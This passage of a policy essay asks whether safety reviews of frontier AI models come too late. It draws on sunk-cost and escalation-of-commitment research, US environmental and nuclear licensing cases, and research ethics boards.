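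Either motive would damage safety review. In a bank, the same managers may approve loans and later judge whether those loans have gone bad. An AI developer has a similar arrangement if its safety reviewers report to the executive who proposed the model. This can distort the outcome even if nobody hides a result. The executive can ask for one more test, or question whether a worrying result would hold up in real use, and reviewers who depend on that executive for promotion may not press the point. Outside testers are freer, though they too have to stay on good terms with the companies.

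The board result gives less reason to hope that oversight from above will solve the problem. If new directors make no difference to how soon a bank admits its losses, directors may depend too heavily on what managers tell them. A board that hears about a model's risks only from the people who built it would be similarly dependent.

### Good reasons to heed past costs, and people who quit too early

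McAfee, Mialon and Mialon would object that much of this behaviour is sensible, because past spending carries information and affects reputations. Umphres's results fit the point about reputation quite well, since her participants thought less of people who stopped. But continuing a project to protect a manager's reputation can still cost the company money, and when the project is a dangerous model, it can do much greater harm to other people.

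The argument from information can also favour stopping. Roth and colleagues report that Garland and co-authors (1990) found no sunk-cost effect among petroleum geologists, who knew this kind of decision well, when they decided whether to keep drilling after a series of dry wells. Each dry well lost money but was also evidence that the next would be dry, and the geologists acted on that evidence. Safety staff who see repeated warnings during a training run might respond in the same way, provided that each test gives them new information about the danger.

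Some experiments with real choices found no sunk-cost effect, or even a reversed one. In a computer game by Friedman and colleagues (2007), players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most of them ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to keep digging. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), who tested the same people twice. Past spending made participants more likely to continue in hypothetical scenarios, but less likely to continue in a task that measured behaviour. Roth and colleagues found the opposite pattern for unfinished projects, with a larger effect in field studies, surveys and other experiments than in scenarios. They had few samples from outside scenarios, so it is still unclear whether scenarios overstate the effect.

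Heath (1995), in *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, suggested that people set a rough budget for a project and stop when their spending reaches it. On this account, they quit too early if the budget runs out just when a little more money would pay off well, and they carry on too long if they never set a budget or can't easily track their spending.

AI projects use a great deal of time and staff effort, which are harder to track than money. But a budget would not necessarily help with safety. A developer could finish training on time and under budget, still have a dangerous model, and find no reason in its accounts to stop. The safety equivalent of a budget would be a limit on risk that the company writes down before it starts spending.

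Textbook cases of the sunk-cost fallacy are also less clear than they look. Roth and colleagues cite Concorde, the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding on the grounds that they should not waste the money already spent. But legal and political ties between the two governments also made it very hard for either to withdraw alone. Some of what looks like a sunk-cost fallacy may be a contractual obligation, like the compute agreements that Anthropic can't cancel.

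### Remedies that researchers have tried

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to stop people from escalating, or putting more money into a failing investment. Escalation fell when people set in advance a minimum result below which they would change course, and also when they were held accountable for how they made the decision. It tended to rise when they were held accountable for the outcome. This seems intuitive, since a person who will answer for a failure has a reason to put off admitting it.

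The findings on accountability have not replicated well. Researchers who followed the original materials as closely as they could found no effect of either kind of accountability, and found none in a second experiment with more participants and a stronger treatment. Companies can't count on a well-documented decision process to prevent sunk-cost bias, although they may have other reasons to want one.

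Planning in advance has somewhat better support. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger et al. (2017) had people form an implementation intention, an if-then plan, to think the decision over carefully at a critical point. In all three experiments, one with a standard escalation scenario and two based on poker, the plan made people less likely to stick to a failing course. The measure is mild because it commits people only to thinking again. A developer could adopt it by deciding in advance when during a training run executives must re-examine the evidence.

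The most natural remedy to draw from Staw's original experiment and the bank study is to hand the decision to someone else. Arkes and Blumer provide some evidence of how much this might help. When they rewrote the aircraft question to describe somebody else's company, the share of students in favour of finishing the plane fell from 85 to 64 per cent. Most students still favoured finishing it even though they had no stake in the project, but only 5 per cent wanted the other company to build the plane if it had not yet started.

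This limits what an independent reviewer can do at the end of training. The reviewer has no past decision to defend, but knows as well as the developers do that the model is nearly finished. Part of the reviewer's reluctance to scrap it would be rational, for the reasons given earlier, and part might come from the completion effect. Earlier review would reduce both, because the model would be further from completion.

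Teaching people about sunk costs does not seem to help much. Roth and colleagues found no significant difference in the sunk cost effect between people with and without a background in business or economics. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had paid for two ski trips that clashed. Among economics students who had covered sunk costs that term, a third chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, about the same as among psychology students. This is weaker evidence, because the students may have had other reasons to choose the expensive trip. When Arkes and Blumer told other students that they had won a free trip, half chose the more expensive one although they had paid for neither, perhaps because they took the price as a sign of quality.

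Roth and colleagues also cite Northcraft and Neale (1986), who found that information about opportunity costs, the other things one could do with the money, reduced escalation. This is one of the easier remedies for an AI company to use. If executives know which other project would get the chips, stopping looks less like waste. Shevlane and colleagues' advice to have other work ready for the machines might therefore both lower the real cost of a pause and make the alternative easier to see.

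### From students and bankers to AI companies

Most of this evidence comes from students answering questions about imaginary companies. Only three of Roth and colleagues' samples consisted of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. Effects on unfinished projects tended to be smaller outside student samples, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for other factors. They warn that research on students may overstate how much managers escalate. Meyer (2012) notes in *Early termination of failing projects* that the experiments usually describe a simple project at a single point in time. A decision about a frontier model takes weeks, involves many people and can end in a delay or a limited release.

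In two recent experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester studied how a past mistake affects the next decision. Managers who had persisted with a failing project responded differently from those who had dropped a promising one too soon. So a company's past mistakes, as well as its spending, may affect its decisions. A company that once held back a model and then saw a rival launch a similar product might be less willing to hold back the next one.

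A bigger difficulty is that the bad news in these experiments is almost always commercial. The plane won't sell, or the product line is losing money, so the decision-maker harms herself by continuing. A safety review may instead find that an excellent product is dangerous, largely to other people. *Wronging past rights* (2019) argues that the sunk-cost bias helps explain why people persist in immoral actions that are unlikely to achieve anything. But a dangerous model may achieve a great deal for its developer, and an executive who releases it may be responding, without any bias, to the incentives described in the previous section.

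A final training run costs a large developer a small part of its annual spending, so its executives might write it off more easily than a student would write off nine-tenths of an imagined research budget. But if Conlon and Garland are right, the amount matters less than how close the model is to completion, and at a late review it is nearly finished.

The bank study is the closest match because it follows professionals making real decisions inside organisations over several years. But a bad loan eventually becomes obvious when the borrower stops paying, while a dangerous model may show no comparable sign before release. Its developer has only test results to go on, and people can keep disputing those as long as they have a reason to.

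## Environmental assessment and plant licensing: review before the concrete is poured

Governments also have to decide when to review plans for dams, roads, oil drilling and power stations. American judges have argued about this timing since the 1960s and have been unusually explicit about why a late review may fail.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they plan to do. An agency usually starts with a short environmental assessment. If this shows the effects would be significant, the agency must write a much fuller environmental impact statement. Otherwise it publishes a finding of no significant impact and goes ahead.

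The Act doesn't prohibit any project. An agency that has properly considered the damage may cause it anyway, and no court can use the Act to overrule that choice. The study can therefore protect the environment only by influencing people who are still willing to change their plans, so courts look closely at when the agency carried it out.

### The point of commitment

An agency must finish its study before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". The phrase began as a heading in impact statements, which must list such commitments, as the one at issue in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *North Slope Borough v. Andrus* (1980) did. In 1979, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made such a commitment the deadline for finishing the study. In practice, the deadline depends more on whether an agency can still refuse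 than on how much it has spent.

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit considered an environmental assessment that the government prepared after promising to support a whale hunt. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, had hunted whales for some 1,500 years and had a treaty right to do so, but they stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had almost wiped out the gray whale. After the whale came off the endangered list in 1994, they asked the government to help them get a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota and help manage the hunt. It did not promise an environmental assessment until July 1997, after a lawyer for opponents of the hunt complained, and it circulated a draft 28 days later. That October, it signed a second agreement with the tribe, and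 four days later it published the final assessment, which found no significant impact.

The court held that NOAA had committed itself in March 1996. If the later assessment had found serious harm, NOAA might have had to break a contract. The judges thought it "highly likely" that this had slanted the assessment, which included a warning that any sign that the government was withdrawing support would cause trouble with the tribe. They also pointed out that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the assessment's result. Such a condition is easy to add while the parties are still negotiating, but Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts for compute don't contain one.

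Judge Kleinfeld dissented, and some of his objections are strong. The majority had not identified a single error in the assessment. It accepted that an agency may prefer an outcome before it begins, so it was hard to see what NOAA had done wrong except write its preference down. He argued that if courts punish agencies for doing that, officials will keep their preferences off the record and choose report writers who reliably share them. He also thought that NOAA could still have refused, because no one could hunt until it issued regulations, and no court would have forced it to issue them. The assessment ran to 200 single-spaced pages and included expensive expert opinions, all of which would have been wasted if the Whaling Commission had turned down the quota, as seemed likely in 1996.

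Kleinfeld is right that nobody proved the assessment was slanted. But a judgement about whether harm is "significant" can be biased without containing an error that a court could identify, so a test that relied on finding errors would miss most bias of this kind. Under the majority's rule, courts don't have to detect the bias, though some studies will be wasted.

The ruling also shows how little a court can do once the commitment exists. The judges asked whether NOAA could review the hunt again with an open mind and considered ordering a full impact statement, but they ordered only a new assessment, which the government would have to show was objective. The government again approved the hunt without a full statement, and in *Anderson v. Evans* the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had to write one. The plan did change in one way during the review. Between the draft assessment and the final one,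 NOAA and the tribe agreed to confine hunting to the open ocean, apparently to spare the whales that live near the coast all year. An agency can make a change like that and still keep its promise, which it can't do if it refuses the plan altogether.

### Selling a lease and keeping the right to refuse

Oil leases show the question of timing more clearly, because the government can sell one years before anyone drills. In the early 1980s, it sold more than 700 leases on about 1.3 million acres of two Montana national forests that are home to grizzly bears and bald eagles, without preparing an environmental impact statement. It reasoned that selling a lease disturbs nothing and that it could study the effects once a company proposed a well.

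In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit divided the leases by whether the government could still forbid use of the land's surface. Some leases barred the company from using the surface without further approval, so the government could sell them without an impact statement. The others let the government impose reasonable conditions on drilling and road-building but not forbid them. Selling these leases was the point of commitment, so the impact statement had to come first. Only 57 leases required further approval for surface use on all of their land, though around 500 more required it on part.

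The government wanted to sell the leases first and do the study later, arguing that a study at this stage would be guesswork because nobody knew where the oil was or which companies would drill for it. The court replied that an agency facing that much uncertainty could sell a lease that lets it refuse drilling later. This is a good answer to the complaint that early review lacks detail, because an agency that knows little has reason to keep its options open. In its brief, *Sun Exploration and Production Company v. Hodel*, the Department of Justice still thought the ruling was wrong and worried that lower courts might demand information no one could have at the leasing stage. But it asked the Supreme Court not to take the case until agencies had tried to comply.

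Other courts have been more sympathetic to the objection. The same brief describes *Park County*, a 1987 case in which the Tenth Circuit required no impact statement for an oil lease because the development plans were not yet concrete enough. The Ninth Circuit held that an offshore lease sale was not an irreversible commitment, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Village of False Pass v. Clark*. Congress has divided offshore leasing, exploration and production into separate stages, each with its own review. For large unexplored areas, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggested leases that grant only the right to drill exploratory wells.

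The worry in lease cases is about legal rights, because the company has often spent money relying on the lease but the government hasn't. Sometimes the agency's own spending changes the decision. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), which the judges in *Metcalf* relied on, the Forest Service wanted to build a road into a forest and study the effects of logging afterwards. The court objected that the finished road would weigh in favor of logging even if the whole project had been a bad idea.

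The arithmetic is the same as for a trained AI model. Suppose the road costs $3 million, the timber would earn $2 million after felling costs, and the agency values the damage from logging at $1 million. Road and logging together lose $2 million. Once the road is built, logging gains $1 million, and an honest official who ignores sunk costs will approve it. The court required the Forest Service to study the road and the logging together before building the road.

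### A mind already made up

In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Watt* (1983), the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, argued that an agency may be unlikely to change its mind even when it is legally free to do so. The Interior Department planned to auction drilling rights off Georges Bank, a fishing ground in the Atlantic. After finishing its impact statement, the department cut its estimate of the oil there by 97 per cent, from 1.73 billion barrels to 55.7 million, but saw no need to revise the statement.

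Less oil would mean less drilling and so less pollution to harm the fish, but the Environmental Law Reporter's *Massachusetts v. Watt* says the court found that the harm would probably fall proportionally less than the oil. The project now offered a thirty-first of the benefit for probably more than a thirty-first of the damage, so officials might reasonably have wanted to reconsider it.

The court rejected the government's argument that the auction itself could do no harm because the buyers would need further permits even to explore. After the sale, the court reasoned, oil companies would put time and effort into planning, and federal and state officials would make their own plans around the leases. Each step would make the decision harder to reverse. If a court later ordered a new impact statement, officials would read it and very likely make the same decision, since it is "far easier to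 influence an initial choice".

Six years later, the court explained its reasoning further in a case about a plan to build a cargo port on an uninhabited island in Maine. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted to halt construction of a causeway to the island while a judge considered whether the impact statement was adequate. Three federal agencies also doubted that it was adequate. For instance, the state wanted six berths, while critics expected the economy to need only two until 2010, and the port would clear 124 acres of wild land instead of the 50 in the statement. The trial judge refused to halt the work because the state could remove the causeway if it lost.

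The trial judge had treated the causeway as reversible because machines could dig it up, without asking whether anyone would order them to. The First Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Judge Stephen Breyer wrote that officials are more reluctant to demolish something almost finished than something they have just begun. Part of the reason is psychological, much like the completion effect in the escalation experiments. But Breyer put at least as much weight on other people. Suppliers, workers, local officials and neighbours grow attached to a project as it advances, and businesses that move to the island would lobby to keep the road. The trial judge reconsidered and halted the development in May 1989, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989).

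These are judges' opinions about how officials behave, and the court gave no figures on how often a late study changes a decision. Judges also see only the projects that somebody sues over, which are probably those where officials are least willing to change course. Still, as the road example shows, officials can rationally reverse fewer decisions after construction than before, and the lobbying that Breyer describes would make reversals even less common.

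In February 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide regulations under the Act, including the instruction to begin a study at the earliest possible time. Agencies now follow their own procedures. The Act still requires the studies, and the appeals courts have not overturned their rulings on timing, but an agency can now argue that the courts were interpreting regulations that no longer exist.

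In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway to carry oil out of Utah. The Court told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study, and said that courts need not cancel a project's approval over a flawed impact statement unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to refuse. In *Watt*, by contrast, the First Circuit had considered it irrelevant that the Interior Department would probably have made the same decision. If Breyer was right about commitment, opponents will rarely be able to show that a better statement might have changed the outcome, because agencies that review a project too late are the least likely to change their minds about it.

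### A dam stopped at the last moment

Breyer contrasted laws that only require a study with laws that limit what an agency may choose. Under the second kind, a court can order an agency to change course no matter how much it has built. The Endangered Species Act is one example, and in *TVA v. Hill* (1978) the Supreme Court applied it to stop the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee. A biologist had found a small endangered fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The Court held that the Act did not allow weighing the fish against the money already spent.

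Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt projects from the Act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico because it had concluded that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. On that view, the project should have been stopped even if the money already spent was ignored. Later that year Congress exempted the dam anyway through a clause in a spending bill, and the Tennessee Valley Authority filled the reservoir.

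This looks like a plain case of escalation of commitment, although the members of Congress who backed the dam also wanted to protect local jobs, and some disputed the committee's figures. The case suggests that even when a court enforces a firm legal threshold, the threshold can still be weakened if the losing side can appeal to someone with the power to change it. In an AI company, the chief executive or the board may have that power over a safety policy.

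### Permission to build, then permission to run

Nuclear power comes closest to a direct test of late review, because for decades American regulators reviewed every plant twice. A company first needed a construction permit, then applied for an operating licence when it had nearly finished building, often after spending billions of dollars.

The arrangement reached the courts over an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, let construction begin in 1956 although its own safety advisers were at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe. The commission found enough evidence that a reactor of this general type could run safely there, and put off a definitive safety finding until the operating licence. Three labour unions sued, arguing that the regulator must be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction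 as before operation.

The unions lost by seven votes to two in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority reasoned that reactor design was changing fast and that engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked insoluble beforehand. The unions feared that the regulator would be unable to ignore an enormous investment when deciding whether to license the reactor's operation. The majority answered that the regulator had no authority to consider the investment, that the company had known from the start that it was building at its own risk, and that judges couldn't assume officials would break the law. Even with a licence, the company could raise the reactor's power only in steps, with a public hearing at each.

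Justice Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that this comes from more than a wish to save the investment: "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" The regulator has its own reputation to protect because it approved the construction. Douglas quoted Senator Humphrey, who had warned Congress in 1954 that a finished plant would put the regulator under considerable pressure to license it, "and justifiably so". Humphrey evidently thought the pressure would be partly reasonable, which makes it harder to resist. Industry witnesses at the time feared the opposite, that the regulator would let them build and then refuse to license the plants.

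The majority's answer deals with only part of the problem. Unlike a developer with a trained model, a regulator that applies a fixed safety standard and is forbidden to weigh costs has no rational reason to accept more risk because a plant is already built. But it still has to judge whether the evidence meets the standard, and a prior commitment can influence that judgement, as the majority in *Metcalf* suspected. The reactor, known as Fermi 1, got its licence, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant. One accident can't show that momentum caused the approval, or that stricter reviewers in 1956 would have foreseen the fault.

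### Two finished plants

Regulators did sometimes refuse. In January 1984, a licensing board of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, denied an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois, which had been largely built two years earlier. According to the appeal ruling, which Fitzgerald (1985) sent to the commissioners in *Review of ALAB-793*, government inspectors had found no serious construction defects, but they had found that contractors were not properly checking the qualifications of their own inspectors, who might therefore have missed such defects.

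The owner, Commonwealth Edison, arranged for qualified people to repeat a sample of the inspections, starting with the first ninety days of each sampled inspector's work. An inspector passed if the second check agreed with at least 95 per cent of the original decisions on matters such as dimensions, and at least 90 per cent on welds, which people judge by eye. The board refused the licence without waiting for the final results. An appeal board agreed that the plant couldn't be licensed while the doubts remained, but sent the case back so that the first board could hear the evidence.

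According to evidence at the new hearing, every sampled inspector from the three contractors met the standard for dimensions and similar matters, but five failed on welds in the first round. Engineers from Sargent & Lundy examined the defects found in the programme and concluded that none affected safety. The firm had designed the plant, so its review was not fully independent. The company repaired some of the defects and left the others. In October 1984, nine months after the refusal, the board authorised the licence.

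Byron counts against the strongest version of Douglas's argument, since the board was willing to turn down a plant that was nearly ready. But the refusal led to more checks and some repairs, after which the plant could run. The board had stressed that it did not think the company incapable of doing the job properly. Late review seems to work best for problems like these, which cost much less to fix than the project is worth. The case does not show what the board would have done about a fault that could not be repaired.

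The Shoreham plant on Long Island had such a fault. Its owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, conceived it in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late and at more than 80 times the original budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. By then the county had concluded that people could not safely leave the island in an accident. State and local officials refused to approve an evacuation plan, and NRC rules required them to take part in one.

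The NRC eventually dropped that rule. In April 1989 it voted 4 to 0 to license Shoreham at full power, making it the first American plant licensed on the basis of an emergency plan written by its owner (Los Angeles Times, *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*). The licence hardly mattered by then, because six weeks earlier the company had agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar, after spending 22 years and more than $5 billion on it. Lochbaum (2012), in *Fission Stories #74*, quotes the New York Daily News comparing the licence to "throwing a bon voyage party for the Titanic" after it had hit the iceberg. The state gave up the licence and dismantled the reactor, which never ran commercially.

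The NRC changed a safety rule that stood between a finished plant and its licence, which fits Douglas's prediction rather well. It may also have had a respectable reason, since local politicians shouldn't be able to veto a plant simply by refusing to plan. The governments that halted Shoreham had neither paid for it nor approved its construction, and their voters would have borne the danger. A late halt is evidently possible when people in that position have real power. This one was also about as expensive as a halt can be. An early decision on evacuation would have avoided most of the expense, because the shape of Long Island, which made evacuation difficult, was already known in 1965.

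Many other projects ended without regulators refusing a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* (2009) reports that by 2009 American regulators had issued 126 operating licences, and that about 100 more plants had entered the licensing process but not completed it "for various reasons". The second figure includes plants that companies gave up for financial reasons, so it does not show how many were stopped by safety review.

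### Moving the decision to the front

Companies disliked being reviewed twice. *Nuclear Licensing* (Lochbaum, 2014) says that they had to win both reviews, while their opponents had to win only one. Even when nobody opposed a plant, the regulator could demand expensive additions from a company that had already spent billions and could hardly abandon the project. In 1989 the NRC therefore introduced a combined licence, which permits a company to build a plant and, with conditions, to run it. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, describes it as a response to the risk that a company would spend heavily on construction and then be refused.

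The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains how the two routes differ. The time estimates in the table are the NRC's and assume a good application. They are taken from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), a group that campaigns for advanced reactors, which quotes them.

| | Two-step licence | Combined licence |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Review of the site and preliminary design | Review of nearly everything an operating licence needs |
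| After construction | Review of the final design and operating procedures | Check that the plant meets criteria written into the licence |
| Public hearing after construction | On request | On request, but only about criteria the plant fails to meet |
| Estimated time for reviews | 6 to 7 years | 3 to 4 years |

Under a combined licence, the regulator still inspects the finished plant and can stop it from starting. But it writes down the tests the plant must pass before construction, when neither side has much to lose from strict standards. This protects the public from the regulator lowering its standards once the plant is built, and the company from the regulator raising them.

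The NRC also settles some individual questions early. A company can get a site approved for ten to twenty years before choosing a reactor, and this review covers obstacles to an emergency plan, the problem that stopped Shoreham. The company can also get permission to prepare the ground before it has a construction permit, if the work doesn't affect nuclear safety and the company agrees to restore the site if the NRC denies the permit. The NRC remains free to deny it even after the company has spent money on this work.

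Early approval makes it harder to change the design later. Before 1989, a company could move a pipe or install newer equipment during construction without asking. With a combined licence, it must apply to amend a design that the NRC has already approved, pay for the NRC's time ($272 an hour in 2014), and give opponents another chance to object. Lochbaum counted more than half a dozen such requests in one year from the owner of the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, some about details of the foundation. Reuters Events' *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* quotes an industry representative who had learned from the first projects the importance of finishing the design before building starts. He added that the worst problems of those projects had little to do with licensing.

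By the estimates in the table, one thorough review takes about half as long as two, although delay is the most common complaint about early review. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the combined licence, because under the two-step route a company can start building after the first review. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers even three to four years too long for smaller and simpler reactors and wants reviews to take one to three. It argues that long reviews deter investors and customers. In 2023, Congress set deadlines of one year for environmental assessments and two years for full environmental impact statements. Deadlines limit delay but also give officials less time to find information that might change their minds.

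Safety review before construction depends on a design complete enough for engineers to work out how the plant should behave. The reactor that the unions challenged in 1956 was too new for that, so the Supreme Court let the regulator postpone its final safety finding. A frontier AI model is more like that reactor than a standard modern one. Before training, the developer knows how much data and computing power it will use, but can't calculate from these what the model will be able to do. The developer could still write down which results would stop a release, much as the NRC sets acceptance criteria, even if it couldn't predict whether the model would produce them.

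The two-step licence is still in use. In May 2025 the Tennessee Valley Authority completed its application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a permit to build a small reactor of a new type at Clinch River. It will need a separate licence to run the plant. The NRC's newest licensing rules, as they stood in May 2026, allow both one-step and two-step licensing. A company with an unfamiliar design may well prefer two steps, so that it can start building before it has settled every detail, and accept the risk that the regulator will later refuse the operating licence.

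## Research ethics review: approval before a study begins

Anyone who wants to test a drug on patients usually needs permission from an ethics board first. Americans call this board an institutional review board, and the British call it a research ethics committee. Its members read the study plan and ask whether the likely benefits justify the risks to participants, and whether participants will have given informed consent. British committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025, typically within about four weeks, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review*.

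Research ethics boards decide before a study starts, and unlike the courts that enforce environmental law, they can forbid it outright. If early timing alone made reviewers strict, these boards would refuse many studies.

### Why boards won't approve a finished study

Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a project that needs review can start only after a committee has given a favourable opinion. The American rule is similar, though some low-risk kinds of study are exempt. The federal office that oversees ethics review boards lists research done without prior approval among its standard findings of noncompliance (OHRP, 2009).

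Studies need ethics approval before they begin partly because nobody can take back a dose of an untested drug. Another reason is researchers' incentives. The philosopher Tim Dare, writing in the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Getting ethics approval after the fact*, argues that if boards approved finished studies, researchers would be tempted to start without permission and apply later, once the results looked worth the trouble. Banning retrospective approval deters them in the same way that a bank's commitment to refuse a second loan deters borrowers in Dewatripont and Maskin's model.

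Dare nevertheless thinks the ban is too rigid. A researcher might take blood samples for a useful study without first getting approval that the board would certainly have given. The results must then go unpublished, which wastes what the participants contributed, or someone must repeat the study and take blood from more people. He would allow rare exceptions, such as when the failure to get approval was clerical.

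UWE Bristol's *Policy for applying for retrospective ethical approval* (2020) allows retrospective approval only if the applicant first shows that the circumstances were exceptional. Forgetting to apply doesn't count. The committee then asks whether it would have approved the study unconditionally beforehand, which may be hard for members to judge once they know how the study turned out. If it would have wanted any changes, it must refuse, however valuable the results are. An AI developer that followed this rule would judge a trained model by the lower risk threshold that applied before training.

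A board that refuses late approval has limited power over data that researchers have already collected. The University of South Alabama tells its researchers that its board can't approve the use of data collected without permission, but also can't make them destroy the data or stop them from publishing it.

### Review while the study runs

Approval can lapse or end. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), American boards can suspend or terminate it, and they must review riskier studies at least once a year. British committees may ask for progress reports and reconsider a favourable opinion when they learn new information. If a committee concludes that it would not have approved the study had it known this information, it alerts the legal enforcement authority or, where there is none, tells the researchers that its opinion is no longer favourable. But British committees trust what applicants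 tell them and are not responsible for how the research is carried out. In many drug trials, a separate monitoring board reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

Researchers mostly obtain approval before starting a study, at least where compliance is audited. *Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) analysed audits of 107 research centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. From 2010 to 2021, auditors examined 2,102 to 4,249 studies a year and found four in total that had gone ahead without the required approval, all before 2013. Continuing a study after missing a yearly review was also rare, peaking at 11 studies in 2014.

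The US health department investigated a complaint that Boston University Medical Center was releasing grant money to researchers before its ethics board had approved their work. It confirmed that a trainee had done unreviewed research under a grant. The department's Office for Human Research Protections found that Howard University's ethics board had missed yearly reviews of numerous studies and that research had continued after approval expired. It also found that the board had approved many studies while still having substantive questions about them, so even early review can happen before reviewers have the information they need.

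Dawson, Lignou and Siriwardhana argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval beforehand has come to be seen as a procedural hurdle covering a few familiar issues. They want boards to review finished studies as well. This could not undo any harm, but it would let a board learn whether its forecasts had been accurate.

### How often boards refuse

Boards refuse very few studies. Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016) report in *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* that in 2015 full British committees rejected 5 per cent of applications at first review, approved 24 per cent and sent 71 per cent back for revision. Of those sent back, 99.9 per cent were later approved, so about 95 per cent of all applications were eventually approved.

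Single committees elsewhere report similar or lower refusal rates. The table gives figures for Berlin from the Landesamt für Gesundheit und Soziales' *Tätigkeitsbericht Ethik-Kommission Berlin 2025*, for Italy from *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity*, for a Thai medical faculty from *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?*, for Israel from *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, and for Kyrgyzstan from *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

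| Committee | Refused | Had to make changes |
|---|---|---|
| UK, full committees, 2015 | 5% | 90% |
| Berlin, 2025 | 4 of 542 (0.7%) | 2% |
| One Italian committee, 2014–2018 | 20 of 822 (2.4%) | 45.5% |
| Thai faculty, clinical studies, 2010–2013 | 2% | 85% |
| Israeli military, 2013–2015 | 19 of 329 (5.8%) | 41% |
| One Kyrgyz committee, 2018–2022 | 0 of 138 | 45% |

The committees define their categories differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. The number of refusals understates how many studies a board prevents. In Berlin, applicants withdrew eight proposals in 2025, twice as many as the commission rejected, and some applicants may have expected a refusal. The Israeli military turned away 13 proposals before they reached its board. Nobody counts the studies that researchers never propose because they know a board would refuse them.

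Still, early review mostly changes plans, and many of the changes are minor, so it shouldn't be thought of as strict. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 87 per cent of applications not approved at first review had problems such as missing information, procedural errors, spelling mistakes or documents that contradicted one another. More serious changes also cost little at this stage, because the researchers only have to rewrite a plan. This may be the main advantage of reviewing early. A board can ask for a safer dose or a clearer consent form without having to choose between accepting a bad study and wasting a good deal of money.

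Even a few weeks' difference in the timing of ethics advice may matter. Dixon-Woods and colleagues evaluated a scheme in which an ethics officer at each of six committees checked applications for problems before the committee met. Approvals at first review did not rise significantly compared with 18 similar committees, and decisions came no faster. However, applicants could not amend an application after submitting it, and in 31 per cent of cases the officer never contacted them before the meeting. Applicants who answered a survey suggested that the help would have been more useful before they applied.

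Far fewer figures exist on how often boards stop a study already under way. The Thai committee deferred or refused 15 per cent of new clinical studies but only 4 per cent of changes to existing ones. Reviewers may be more lenient towards a study in progress, or the changes may have been small.

It's also unclear how well the system protects people. Tsan and Puglisi point out that testing this by sending only half of a set of studies to a board would be illegal and arguably unethical. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US government's audit office, found that officials inspect few of the roughly 2,300 American boards. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The report, as the University of Pennsylvania quotes it, also says regulators haven't assessed whether the boards are effective, largely because they haven't settled on how to do it.

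### The bird-flu papers

Ethics boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study rather than the wider public. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* that, under US rules, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A study with no human participants may never reach a board, even if its results could endanger millions of people.

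In 2011, two groups of virologists finished studies of this kind, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both studied H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and what warning signs to look for. Both groups produced laboratory viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups.

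Serious concern arose only after the papers had been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read them. In December 2011 the panel advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. By then, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

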